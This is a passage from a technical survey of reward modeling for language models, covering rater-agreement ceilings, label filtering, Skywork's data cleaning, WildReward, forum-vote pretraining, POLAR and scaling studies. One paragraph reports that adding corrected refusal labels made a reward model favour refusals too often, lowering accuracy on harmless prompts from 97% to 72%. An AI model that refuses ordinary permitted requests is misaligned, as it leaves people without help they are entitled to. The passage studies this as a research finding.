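An overall agreement rate $A$ therefore fixes the average of $d^2$ at $2A-1$, but the ceiling depends on the average of $d$. Since $d$ lies between 0 and 1, it is never smaller than $d^2$, so its average is at least $2A-1$. The average also cannot exceed $\sqrt{2A-1}$, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. Together, these limits give

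$$A \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

The table applies these limits to four groups of raters.

| Raters | Agreement between two raters | Ceiling for matching one rater |
|---|---:|---:|
| InstructGPT, screened raters | 72.6% | 73–84% |
| InstructGPT, second group | 77.3% | 77–87% |
| BigCodeArena, two programmers | 83.2% | 83–91% |
| TASTE, professional designers | 58% | 58–69% |

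The TASTE figure of about 58% is the average rate at which two designers on a panel agreed. The panels of five were unanimous on 17% of the pairs they judged, split 4–1 on 36% and split 3–2 on 47%. Six of the ten possible pairs of designers agree in a 4–1 split, and four agree in a 3–2 split.

Zhu and colleagues report a ceiling of 74.1%, which is the average share of the panel that sided with the majority. Each designer's own vote therefore counts toward the majority it is compared with. Five people tossing coins would score 69% by the same measure. Comparing each designer with the other four, with half credit for ties, gives about 60%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which studies emotion labels, avoids this kind of circularity by estimating the ceiling from half of the raters and testing on the other half.

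A model can reach higher accuracy when predicting a panel's majority choice than when predicting one person's choice. If 84% of raters favored the same response in each comparison, a model that always picked that response would match a single rater 84% of the time and the majority of a three-person panel 93% of the time. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the builder also reports how many people judged each pair.

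A model that is given the judge's identity could exceed the ceiling for a mixed population, particularly if identifiable groups disagree. It would still be limited by each person's inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. With only 75 comparisons, the overall rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

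### When cleaning hides disagreement

Many datasets report agreement after removing the judgments that disagree. The usual measure is weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and penalizes large differences more than small ones. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found a kappa of 0.389 for preference judgments in HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for those in MultiPref, in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each of 10,461 comparisons (*ResponseRank*, 2025). HelpSteer3-Preference reports 0.890 for its own judgments and 0.878 for the filtered HelpSteer2 preferences.

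Better raters may explain part of the difference, but the filter also contributes. HelpSteer3 collected three to five judgments per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Suppose five raters give −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favor the first response. The filter keeps 1, 2 and 2, so the dataset records a clear preference for the second response, although two of the five raters preferred the first. With five raters and only two options, at least three raters would always agree, so this filter would produce perfect agreement even from random answers.

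Filtering can still make sense when a builder wants a model to recognize factual errors, because it removes careless ratings. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that keeping the three closest ratings and removing untrusted raters raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706. But this filter also turns a 3–2 split into apparent consensus, so a builder who wants to know what share of readers will like something should keep all the judgments.

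### How Skywork cleaned 40 million pairs

Liu and colleagues, at Skywork AI, combined human and model labels to clean a much larger collection. They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% contained prompts or responses written by language models. The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs and ran for eight rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Annotators label some pairs by hand. For each pair, a language model first writes notes on the type of task, the qualities a user would want and how to judge them. Annotators can correct these notes and consult search engines or language models, but they make the final decision.
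2. The team trains a Bradley–Terry reward model on pairs labeled by language models and tests it on the human-labeled pairs.
3. For each human-labeled pair, the team retrieves similar pairs from the unverified pool, taking more where the reward model did badly. If the reward model gave the human's choice a probability $p$ of 0.5 or less, the team takes eight. Otherwise it takes $8(1-p)$, rounded up, which is four pairs for $p=0.6$ and one for $p=0.9$.
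4. Several language models label the retrieved pairs. Their prompt includes up to eight similar pairs that people have already labeled. Each language model answers several times, and the team combines the answers.

Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which implies a total of roughly 100,000.

The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without new human labels. The team used the best reward model from the first stage and trained another on only the human-verified pairs. They kept a pair if the existing label agreed with the new model and with either the first-stage model or the language-model judges, so the judges were needed only when the first-stage model disagreed with the label. This left 26 million pairs. In a check of random samples, people agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of its label reversals.

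### Quality against quantity

The team tested whether this cleaning helped on an earlier version with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncleaned pairs to the starting data brought almost no improvement. The next table gives the average benchmark scores of reward models trained on the data available after the eighth round.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Uncleaned pairs | 72.2 |
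| Pairs filtered by models alone | 74.2 |
| Pairs filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 83.0 |

Human guidance added about five points here, and reversing bad labels added another four. After cleaning, just 290,000 or so pairs, 1.8% of the 16 million, were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

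In a separate test of a single round, filtering with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The benefit depended heavily on how the annotators worked. When they had only the conversation and the two responses, their labels improved the starting model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had the model-written notes, and 3.2 when they could also use search engines and language models. The advantage of human labels therefore came mostly from annotators who had time and tools to check the answers. This makes sense because about three-quarters of the pairs in the collection concern objective questions, but it also makes the result weaker evidence about matters of taste.

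The final models range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The smallest averages 70.9 across seven benchmarks, close to the 71.2 of Skywork's earlier 27-billion-parameter model. It scores higher than the larger model on a benchmark of checkable answers (68.3 to 61.9) but much lower on RewardBench 2 (61.3 to 75.3), where it has particular trouble with questions that have several equally good answers. The 1.7-billion-parameter model averages 75.2, above the 73.8 of the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model. The best 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million pairs averages 85.8.

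The base models also changed between generations, so the new data don't account for all of the improvement. Two models with about 8 billion parameters, both trained on the same 26 million pairs, differ by 6.5 points because one started from Llama 3.1 and the other from Qwen3. Comparing models built on the same base is a fairer test of the data. Liu and colleagues' version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, trained on their data, averaged 74.0, while another team's reward model built on the same base averaged 65.8.

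Most of the benchmark labels came from automatic methods, so the team also tested its models on held-out human judgments. The best 8-billion-parameter model matched 81.2% of them, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. When the team used this model as the reward model for reinforcement learning, a policy trained from the Llama 3.1 8B base model averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 when it used the earlier 27-billion-parameter model.

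Skywork-Reward-V2 models were much worse at predicting when people prefer personalized answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked 87 people to compare two answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. The models received the same information but predicted only 58.8% of the clear preferences on average. Training on the cleaned data had taught them a lot about which answers are correct and well written, but not about when a particular person wants a personalized reply.

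### Judgments from ordinary conversations

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model without comparisons. They started from WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, and treated each user's next message as a possible judgment of the previous answer. Most of these messages contain no judgment. In a sample of 10,000, about 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive.

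A language model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted the messages into five levels: explicit rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. A relevant follow-up question could count as positive engagement, and the model labeled unclear messages neutral. To recover praise that this cautious rule had missed, the researchers relabeled a neutral message as positive if it closely resembled a positive one within two turns of the same conversation, which added about 12,310 examples. They also corrected 572 cases in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. Dropping the remaining neutral messages left 186,000 rated answers.

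Each example has a rating from 1 to 4 instead of a winner and a loser. The model estimates three probabilities, that the rating $y$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and adds them up:

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is the expected rating, 2.6. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, it is meaningful on its own, so a builder can compare answers to different prompts or set a minimum score.

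The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. No earlier reward model in the paper's comparison exceeded 62.8%. On real human preferences from Chatbot Arena, it scored 62.5%, slightly below the best earlier model's 64.6%. The comparison omits Skywork-Reward-V2, whose model on the same Qwen3 8B base does better on every benchmark the two papers share. Skywork's lead is small on the hard part of RM-Bench (70.1% to 69.7%) but about eight points on the Arena preferences (70.6% to 62.5%). Training on conversation data is therefore a cheap way to match older reward models, but it has not matched training on carefully cleaned comparisons.

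A few labels can have a large effect. Including the 572 corrected refusals raised how often a 4-billion-parameter version preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. It also lowered accuracy on harmless prompts, where the helpful answer should beat a refusal, from 97.0% to 72.0%. The corrected model is better overall on these two tests, but it favors refusals too often.

Models also did better when the same amount of training data came from ten times as many users, though the data covered only English and Chinese. This is an advantage of conversation logs over ratings from a small paid team.

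Peng and colleagues also used the model to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Llama wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained it to favor the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. Llama's average across six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM supplied the scores. When the researchers instead collected all the answers before training began, the average rose only to 58.6.

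## Pretraining on votes and other cheap signals

Careful human labels are slow to collect (Skywork's effort took nine months), and many fine-tuning datasets have only a few thousand. Votes on public forums are free and far more plentiful. StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, yields about 15 million comparisons from its votes. But a vote records what forum users thought of a post, which differs somewhat from what chatbot users want from an answer, so builders rarely train on votes alone. They use votes for preference pretraining, a large training stage between ordinary language-model pretraining and fine-tuning on selected human judgments. If this stage teaches the model what good answers have in common, fine-tuning needs fewer human labels.

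### The first experiments

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced this stage at Anthropic in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Their pairs came from StackExchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism. Each pretraining dataset typically had millions of pairs, while the fine-tuning datasets had thousands or tens of thousands. The researchers fine-tuned on seven tasks: judging summaries, choosing the most sensible continuation of a described event (the HellaSwag test), and five sets of questions about ethics. Although these tasks have little in common with forum posts, preference pretraining significantly improved accuracy with 500 fine-tuning pairs for models with more than about a billion parameters. It did not seem to help smaller models. With 5,000 pairs, the benefit was smaller.

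The format of the pairs also mattered. Askell and colleagues turned each preference into two training pairs by adding a label to the front of each text. If forum users preferred text A to text B, the model was trained to score "GOOD: A" above "BAD: A", and "BAD: B" above "GOOD: B". After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, models first trained on these labeled pairs were about 5 points more accurate than models first trained on ordinary pairs, which put A above B. The difference fell to 2 points after fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs.

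This result surprised some of the team, because the final task is to rank texts and ordinary pairs teach ranking directly. Their explanation is that ordinary pairs teach the model a fixed ranking of forum texts, which fine-tuning has to undo when the new task ranks texts differently. In the relabeled pairs, both sides contain the same text, so the model learns whether a label fits the text without learning to rank one text above another. An experiment with synthetic data appeared to confirm this explanation.

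The team also tried replacing the worse Reddit text in each pair with text from a language model, so the worse text needed no votes. These pairs worked significantly better than ordinary Reddit pairs for HellaSwag and somewhat better for summaries, but the results on ethics were mixed. All the wrong answers in HellaSwag and many of the summaries came from language models, so the model may simply have learned to tell human writing from machine writing.

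### From votes to comparisons

For WorldPM, Wang and colleagues expanded preference pretraining to the 15 million StackExchange pairs, about 30 billion tokens. They scored each reply by subtracting its downvotes from its upvotes and adding one if the asker had accepted the reply. Each pair consists of two replies to the same question with different scores, and the higher-scoring reply counts as preferred. Much of the forum is unusable, since most questions have only one reply and many replies have no upvotes.

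Pairs with a lead of only one or two votes were about as useful for training as pairs with large leads. The researchers trained separate models on pairs with leads of 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and at least 11 votes, and their average scores on five benchmarks were 70.3, 71.3, 71.3 and 70.7. The differences were larger on some individual benchmarks. The model trained on the smallest leads scored lower than the one trained on the largest on RewardBench (79.9 versus 85.2) but higher on RM-Bench (75.2 versus 71.1).

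The choice of forum mattered much more. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each forum and tested it without fine-tuning on human labels. The table includes ArmoRM for comparison.

| Training data | Chatbot Arena preferences | Checkable answers | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 62.8 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 62.3 |
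| StackExchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 71.7 |
| StackExchange, mathematics board only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 71.6 |
| ArmoRM | 60.2 | 64.3 | 72.4 |

The model pretrained on StackExchange votes outperformed the Reddit and Quora models on all five benchmarks. Stricter moderation is a likely reason. When the team removed pairs whose votes contradicted an existing reward model's scores, the Quora model improved on every benchmark, but the StackExchange model improved noticeably only on checkable answers. The StackExchange votes apparently contained fewer mistakes that a reward model can detect.

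A model trained only on the mathematics board did almost as well as one trained on the whole network, even at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer in ordinary conversation. Models trained only on programming questions, or only on the remaining boards, also scored about the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences do not depend on the topic, but a narrower reading fits the data equally well. All the boards have similar rules and reward complete, correct answers to the question asked, so a model can learn that standard from any of them. Votes from Reddit, which also covers a huge range of topics, transferred badly.

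### How much the votes add to human labels

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned both an ordinary base model and WorldPM on each of three datasets: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 comparisons), UltraFeedback (about 100,000), and a collection from the RLHFlow project (about 800,000). The next table shows the average of the 18 reward-model tests reported for each combination, after a correction for length and formatting.

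| Fine-tuning comparisons | 7B, no votes | 7B, with votes | 72B, no votes | 72B, with votes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7,000 | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.0 | 81.3 |
| 100,000 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 81.0 |
| 800,000 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 82.3 |

The benefit is largest with the fewest labels. For the larger model, it falls from 3.3 points to 1.4 and then to 0.3 as the number of labels grows. With 7,000 comparisons, only one of the 18 scores dropped when the model started from WorldPM, but with 800,000 comparisons, seven did. The smaller model still gained 1.3 points at 800,000, perhaps because it had more left to learn. The datasets also differ in quality and in who labeled them, so the number of labels may not explain the whole pattern.

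In the table, 7,000 comparisons plus the votes did about as well as 800,000 comparisons alone, scoring 78.5 versus 78.6 for the smaller model and 81.3 versus 82.0 for the larger. This is a strong argument for starting from a model already trained on votes when a builder can collect only a few thousand careful labels.

In Qwen's own pipeline, starting the reward model from WorldPM raised the policy's scores by 7.9 points on in-house coding tests, 5.0 on following instructions and 4.6 on creative writing, but only 1.1 on open questions.

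### Recognizing who wrote a response

The supply of votes is limited, and model builders can't get more on demand. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, a method that pretrains a model to recognize whether two responses came from the same policy. Language models can produce unlimited data for this task.

For each prompt, one language model writes two responses, $a$ and $a'$, and a different one writes a third, $b$. The reward model reads the prompt, a reference response and a candidate, and outputs a score $r(x, \text{reference}, \text{candidate})$. With $a$ as the reference, it should give $a'$ a higher score than $b$. The loss has the Bradley–Terry form:

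$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,a,a') - r(x,a,b)\big)$$

Nobody says which response is better. In half the cases or so, $b$ might be the one a reader would choose.

The argument for this task starts from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Suppose the algorithm maximizes a reward $r$ minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The best possible policy then gives each response the probability $\pi^*(y|x) = \pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

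$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it does not affect comparisons between responses. Choosing a reward therefore means choosing a target policy, and a response gets a high reward if the target policy is much more likely than the starting policy to produce it. Dou and colleagues infer that a model that can measure differences between policies could provide rewards for any target. The formula doesn't show that measuring these differences helps predict what people like, so the case for POLAR depends on experiments.

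The pretraining data came from 184 policies, including 78 checkpoints from the training of a single model. Most prompts were opening fragments of web and book text of the kind used to train language models, and a small share were instructions. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, about 120 times as much text as WorldPM, using 912 GPUs for 175 hours. The 1.8-billion-parameter model was trained on 0.94 trillion tokens.

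Human judgment enters during fine-tuning, which uses about 150,000 prompts. People ranked three responses to each from best to worst, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. The best one becomes the reference, and the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,y_2) - r(x,y_1,y_3)\big)$$

The model learns to score the second-best response above the worst when it can see the best.

### What POLAR's pretraining contributes

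Dou and colleagues tested this skill on RMB, a benchmark of ranked responses, by giving the model the top response and asking it to choose between the next two. POLAR-7B was on average 5.8 points more accurate than a version of WorldPM ten times its size. POLAR-7B scored 81.0% on science and technology questions, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier model, and 85.5% on creative writing, compared with 57.9%.

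POLAR's overall advantage is smaller than its advantage in these categories. POLAR-1.8B averaged 74.0%, while Skywork's earlier 27-billion-parameter model averaged 72.4% without any reference. Some categories also seem tiny. For example, the main models' reasoning scores are all consistent with a test of just 13 questions. Earlier reward models usually did worse when the researchers put the reference in the prompt, but those models had not been trained with references, so the comparison favors POLAR.

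An ablation, which removes one part of a method to see what it contributed, is more informative. The team fine-tuned models on the same ranked examples, with references but without POLAR's pretraining. These models were competitive at predicting preferences but clearly worse as reward models. Training raised a policy's average score on 20 benchmarks from 56.5 to 63.2 with POLAR-7B as the reward model, to 60.8 with a reward model that had skipped pretraining, and to 59.7 with one that had neither pretraining nor references. Pretraining therefore accounts for about 2.4 of the 6.7 points gained, and references for about 1 more.

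Similarly, POLAR's two sizes predicted preferences about equally well, but the larger one was the better reward model for all four policies. The table gives the policies' average scores on the 20 benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | WorldPM-72B | POLAR-1.8B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.5 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | 49.6 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
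| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 70.5 |

The gap between the two POLAR models ranges from 0.6 points to 3.6. Nearly two-thirds of the largest gap, on Llama, comes from five general chat benchmarks. Even so, the pattern is a reason not to choose a reward model by its accuracy on preference tests alone. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) supports this with a different kind of model, which learns without labels to score each step of a solution. That model was useful for training policies and checking answers even though it did not locate the wrong steps perfectly.

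POLAR's main practical drawback is that every prompt used to train a policy needs a reference. Dou and colleagues generated 1.25 million of them with models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The policies might have improved just by imitating these references, so the team also tried fine-tuning policies directly on them. InternLM3-8B stayed at 56.4 with this fine-tuning but reached 63.2 with POLAR-7B, and the two other policies tested also did much better with POLAR. But a builder without a stronger model to supply references would have to pay people to write them, and for open-ended requests a reference may represent only one of many good answers.

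### Ranking true text above false

Comparisons can also come from ordinary text, without votes, rankings or a collection of policies. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) split web documents into a beginning and an ending. They treat the true ending as the preferred response and endings from other documents in the same training batch as rejected ones. If a page begins with a quadratic equation, the model should score the lines that solve it above a passage about prime numbers.

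Training reward models on just 11 million tokens of mathematical web text raised their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points and their accuracy on its mathematics questions by up to 16.1 points. These are the largest gains among several starting models, so typical gains are smaller. Accuracy also rose on safety and general questions, which the training text did not cover. The reward models matched or beat strong models of similar size that had learned from labeled comparisons when used for best-of-N sampling and for training policies on mathematics.

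Li, Fan and colleagues (*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, 2026) applied the idea to descriptions of images. They changed one detail in each of a set of web captions, so that "two brown horses beside a red fence" became "two brown horses beside a blue fence", and the model had to score the original higher. Simple text edits produced 22,000 such pairs in ten seconds on one processor core. They froze Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text as input, and trained only a linear head on one of its middle layers. For the 2-billion-parameter version, the head has 2,048 adjustable numbers. They used labeled data only to choose the layer.

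The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, a test of judging answers about images, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. The two models scored about the same on two other benchmarks. With 15,000 training pairs from each source, the frozen model scored 3 to 4 points higher on one benchmark and 2 to 5 points higher on another using the altered captions than using a curated set of pairs with AI labels.

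The head is too small to have learned much about horses or fences. The frozen network already represented whether a caption matched its image, and training found a direction in its internal states that separates matching captions from mismatched ones. Fan and colleagues' experiment used little text, which suggests that their training also mostly taught the model to use information it already contained.

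### Learning from one's own verdicts

Self-training is a different way to use unlabeled text. A model trained on some labeled comparisons predicts labels for new ones, then trains on its own predictions. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) used this method and kept only the model's most confident predictions.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, extended the method to a generative judge that writes an explanation before its verdict. It begins with a considerable number of labels:

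1. The team trains a helper model on 40,500 human comparisons with written explanations from HelpSteer3. The helper reads a comparison and its verdict, and writes a justification.
2. The helper writes justifications for a million labeled comparisons that have none. The judge trains on the results.
3. The judge labels 500,000 unlabeled pairs from StackExchange. It judges each pair several times, and the team takes the majority verdict and drops pairs with low confidence. The helper adds justifications, and the judge trains again on everything collected so far.
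4. The team repeats the third step twice with new pairs, then fine-tunes the judge on HelpSteer3.

The 8-billion-parameter judge scored 85.7% on RM-Bench. A judge trained on the same labeled comparisons without this procedure scored 79.2%, and a model with a scalar head scored 76.0%. The gain comes from both the justifications and the unlabeled pairs. Accuracy rose most as the training set grew from zero to 1.5 million examples, but those sets mixed labeled and unlabeled data, so it is unclear how much the unlabeled data contributed.

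Majority votes and confidence filters remove inconsistent or low-confidence verdicts, but they don't remove mistakes the judge makes consistently. If the judge always prefers the longer answer, it will do so with high confidence, and the next round of training will reinforce that preference. Self-training can make a judge apply its standards more reliably, but correcting those standards requires labels or some other outside source.

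### What such a model knows about preferences

WorldPM's fine-tuning results suggest that pretraining on forum votes helps a model recognize correct work more than it helps with matters of taste. With fine-tuning on 7,000 human comparisons, pretraining on votes raised the 72-billion-parameter model's average by 5.2 points on the eight tests with checkable answers, but by only 1.2 on the three tests of subjective preference. One of those three was already near its maximum, but the other two rose by just 1.9 and 0.8 points. The smaller model's two averages rose by 2.6 and 1.4 points.

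A model trained on votes also learns some of the voters' habits. Longer StackExchange replies tend to get more votes, and Wang and colleagues found that WorldPM relied on length even more than the voters did. Early in training, it was right on 82% of pairs where voters preferred the longer reply, but only 57% of pairs where they preferred the shorter one. The second figure rose as training continued while the first held steady, so with enough data the model learned to rely somewhat less on length.

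POLAR's pretraining teaches something further from preference, mostly how to recognize responses that resemble a good answer it has been given. Before fine-tuning, the 1.8-billion-parameter model chose the better response 66.3% of the time. Picking the response most similar to the reference answer, as measured by an OpenAI embedding model, was right 65.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on ranked examples raised POLAR's accuracy to 74.0%.

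Some of that remains after fine-tuning. In one of Dou and colleagues' examples, the question is how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and the reference is a single sentence giving the answer, three. POLAR-7B scores an exact copy of the reference at 0.69 and a correct paraphrase at −1.34. A response that reaches the right answer by spelling out the word and counting scores −6.48, far below the paraphrase but above the best wrong answer, which scores −9.52. A reader who wanted to see the working might well prefer this response to the paraphrase.

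For methods that rank true text above false, Li and colleagues work out what the score measures. Let $p(y|x)$ be the probability of a response among the true examples and $q(y|x)$ its probability among the rejected ones. If the model could assign any score it liked, the loss would be lowest (setting aside the comparisons between a caption and its own altered copy) at

$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)} + C$$

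where $\beta$ is a fixed scaling factor and $C$ a constant. A response gets a high score if it is common among the true examples and rare among the rejected ones. Nothing in the formula refers to quality. The builder decides what the model will treat as worse by choosing the rejected examples.

It is easy to choose rejected captions badly. When they all came from other images, the head was 99% accurate in training but did worse on the benchmark than the untrained model. It had learned to match topics and to use shortcuts based on length and style. When the rejected captions were a model's descriptions of the same images, accuracy on one benchmark fell to 36%, well below chance, because human and machine captions differ in style and length as well as in accuracy. Askell and colleagues had found that pairs of human and machine text helped, but they then fine-tuned on human labels, which could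 correct a preference for human style that a model without human labels would keep.

Even when the pairs are well chosen, heads trained on different pairs can score about the same on one benchmark and differ on another. Li and colleagues trained two heads on separate subsets of the altered captions, grouped by how clearly another vision model could detect the edit. The heads scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the benchmark used for development. On VL-RewardBench, one scored 78.4% at judging hallucinations (descriptions of things that are not in the image) and 56.8% on reasoning, while the other scored 72.0% and 63.4%.

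The heads trained on altered captions also did no better in best-of-N sampling on captions than taking the captioning model's single most likely output. The researchers then sampled responses from the policy itself, used automatic checks to sort right from wrong, and trained a new head on 3,462 pairs of the policy's own successes and failures. This head was better at catching the policy's mistakes and reduced the share of captions mentioning absent objects by 5.1 points. It was worse at judging other models' mistakes, scoring only 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for two of the earlier heads.

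## How much data and how large a model

Developers of a preference model can spend their budget on more comparisons, a larger base model or pretraining on forum votes. Researchers have measured the returns on each since 2020. The gains per dollar usually shrink as spending grows, and extra forum votes sometimes bring no gain on matters of taste.

### The first measurements

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al.) trained seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, doubling the model's size raised accuracy about as much as tripling the data.

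The larger model also did better on summaries of news articles, a kind of text that was not in the training data. The model with 1.3 billion parameters matched raters' choices 62.4% of the time, and the one with 6.7 billion matched them 66.5% of the time. This is a gain of about 1.7 points per doubling in size, close to the rate for the original Reddit posts. Two raters agreed 66.9% of the time, so the larger model did about as well as a second person. That level of agreement means the highest possible accuracy in matching one rater is between 67% and 79%, so the model may still have had room to improve.

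At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, made similar measurements on chatbot conversations. They used seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the last, and gave all of them preference pretraining. On comparisons of helpfulness, the results roughly fit

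$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{8\times 10^{4}}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. The paper does not state the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, doubling the data adds 1.0 points and doubling the model adds 0.5. If the base is 10, the gains are 0.45 and 0.2. Either way, doubling the data was worth about twice as much as doubling the model, the reverse of the result for summaries.

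The tasks may explain the difference. Checking a summary against a post requires comprehension, which improves with model size. The chat labels also seem to have been noisier, and more data helps to average out noise. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% for OpenAI's researchers and raters. When Bai and colleagues trained their models on OpenAI's summary comparisons, the simple formula no longer fit, and accuracy changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. A builder therefore cannot assume that the trade-off between data and model size measured on one dataset will hold on another.

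Both sets of results show roughly logarithmic gains, so large improvements require much larger increases in scale. Under the natural-log reading of Anthropic's formula, raising accuracy from 72% to 75% with data alone takes 7.4 times as many comparisons, or about 590,000 instead of 80,000. Reaching 78% would take 4.4 million. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fits an even slower curve, the square root of a logarithm, to the improvement in a policy selected or trained with such a model.

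The exact mixture of training data matters less for a larger model, a benefit that average accuracy does not capture. Bai and colleagues trained models on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data and tried giving the harmlessness examples ten times as much weight. This raised the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest.

### Which comparisons count

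Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, repeated the data measurements on four public datasets, using models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset rose with more training data, at a rate that varied by dataset. Average gains were highest on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, at 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling of the training data. Larger models gained less from each doubling.

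On RewardBench, which covers a wider range of tasks, more data often didn't change the score and sometimes lowered it. The choice of dataset mattered more. SafeRLHF gave the best safety results at every size, and 10,000 of its examples beat 140,000 from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Adding a large general dataset, even a free one, may therefore not help a model built for one purpose and could make it worse.

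Shen and colleagues also reversed 30% of the training labels at random. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, which the researchers describe as robust. This measure understates the loss because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A model that falls from 70% to 65% keeps 93% of its accuracy but loses a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Reversing labels at random also moves the predicted probabilities towards 50%, which harms forecasts more than rankings.

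A very small model can lack the capacity to benefit from all the available data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained a model with 125 million parameters on increasing shares of a human-labeled dataset. The model's average accuracy was 60.4% with a tenth of the data, 64.8% with three-tenths, 65.6% with four-tenths and 64.9% with half.

Choosing pairs better can partly make up for having fewer of them. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026), each pair contained the best of N responses and another response from the same batch. A model trained on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, although generating all the responses for it took twice as much computation. The labels came from a Skywork reward model, which can score 16 responses as easily as two. A person would need much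 longer to find the best of 16, so human labeling time would fall by less than a factor of four.

*ResponseRank* reports that its method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training on RewardBench with about 30% fewer pairs, using agreement among raters to measure how strong each preference was. The dataset had four judgments per pair, so a builder who had to buy them would pay for more judgments in total. The method is worth using if a builder already has several judgments per pair. Response time, which costs nothing to record, did not work as a substitute for rater agreement.

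### WorldPM's scaling curves

These studies used at most a few hundred thousand comparisons. For WorldPM, Wang and colleagues trained base models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million StackExchange pairs. They trained each model on every pair once, in 1,536 steps of about 10,000 pairs, so the training loss at each step came from pairs that were new to the model.

The training loss fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pairs. At about 12.6 million pairs, the 72-billion-parameter model's loss dropped suddenly as its gradient briefly spiked. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. This is a guess based on two curves from one run. A change in the data at that point could also lower the loss, and repeating the run with the pairs in a different order would help distinguish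 these explanations.

The researchers then computed the test loss on 12 sets of comparisons from outside the forum at different points in training, and divided the sets into three groups. The table shows how the loss in each group changed as the number of training pairs grew.

| Tests | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
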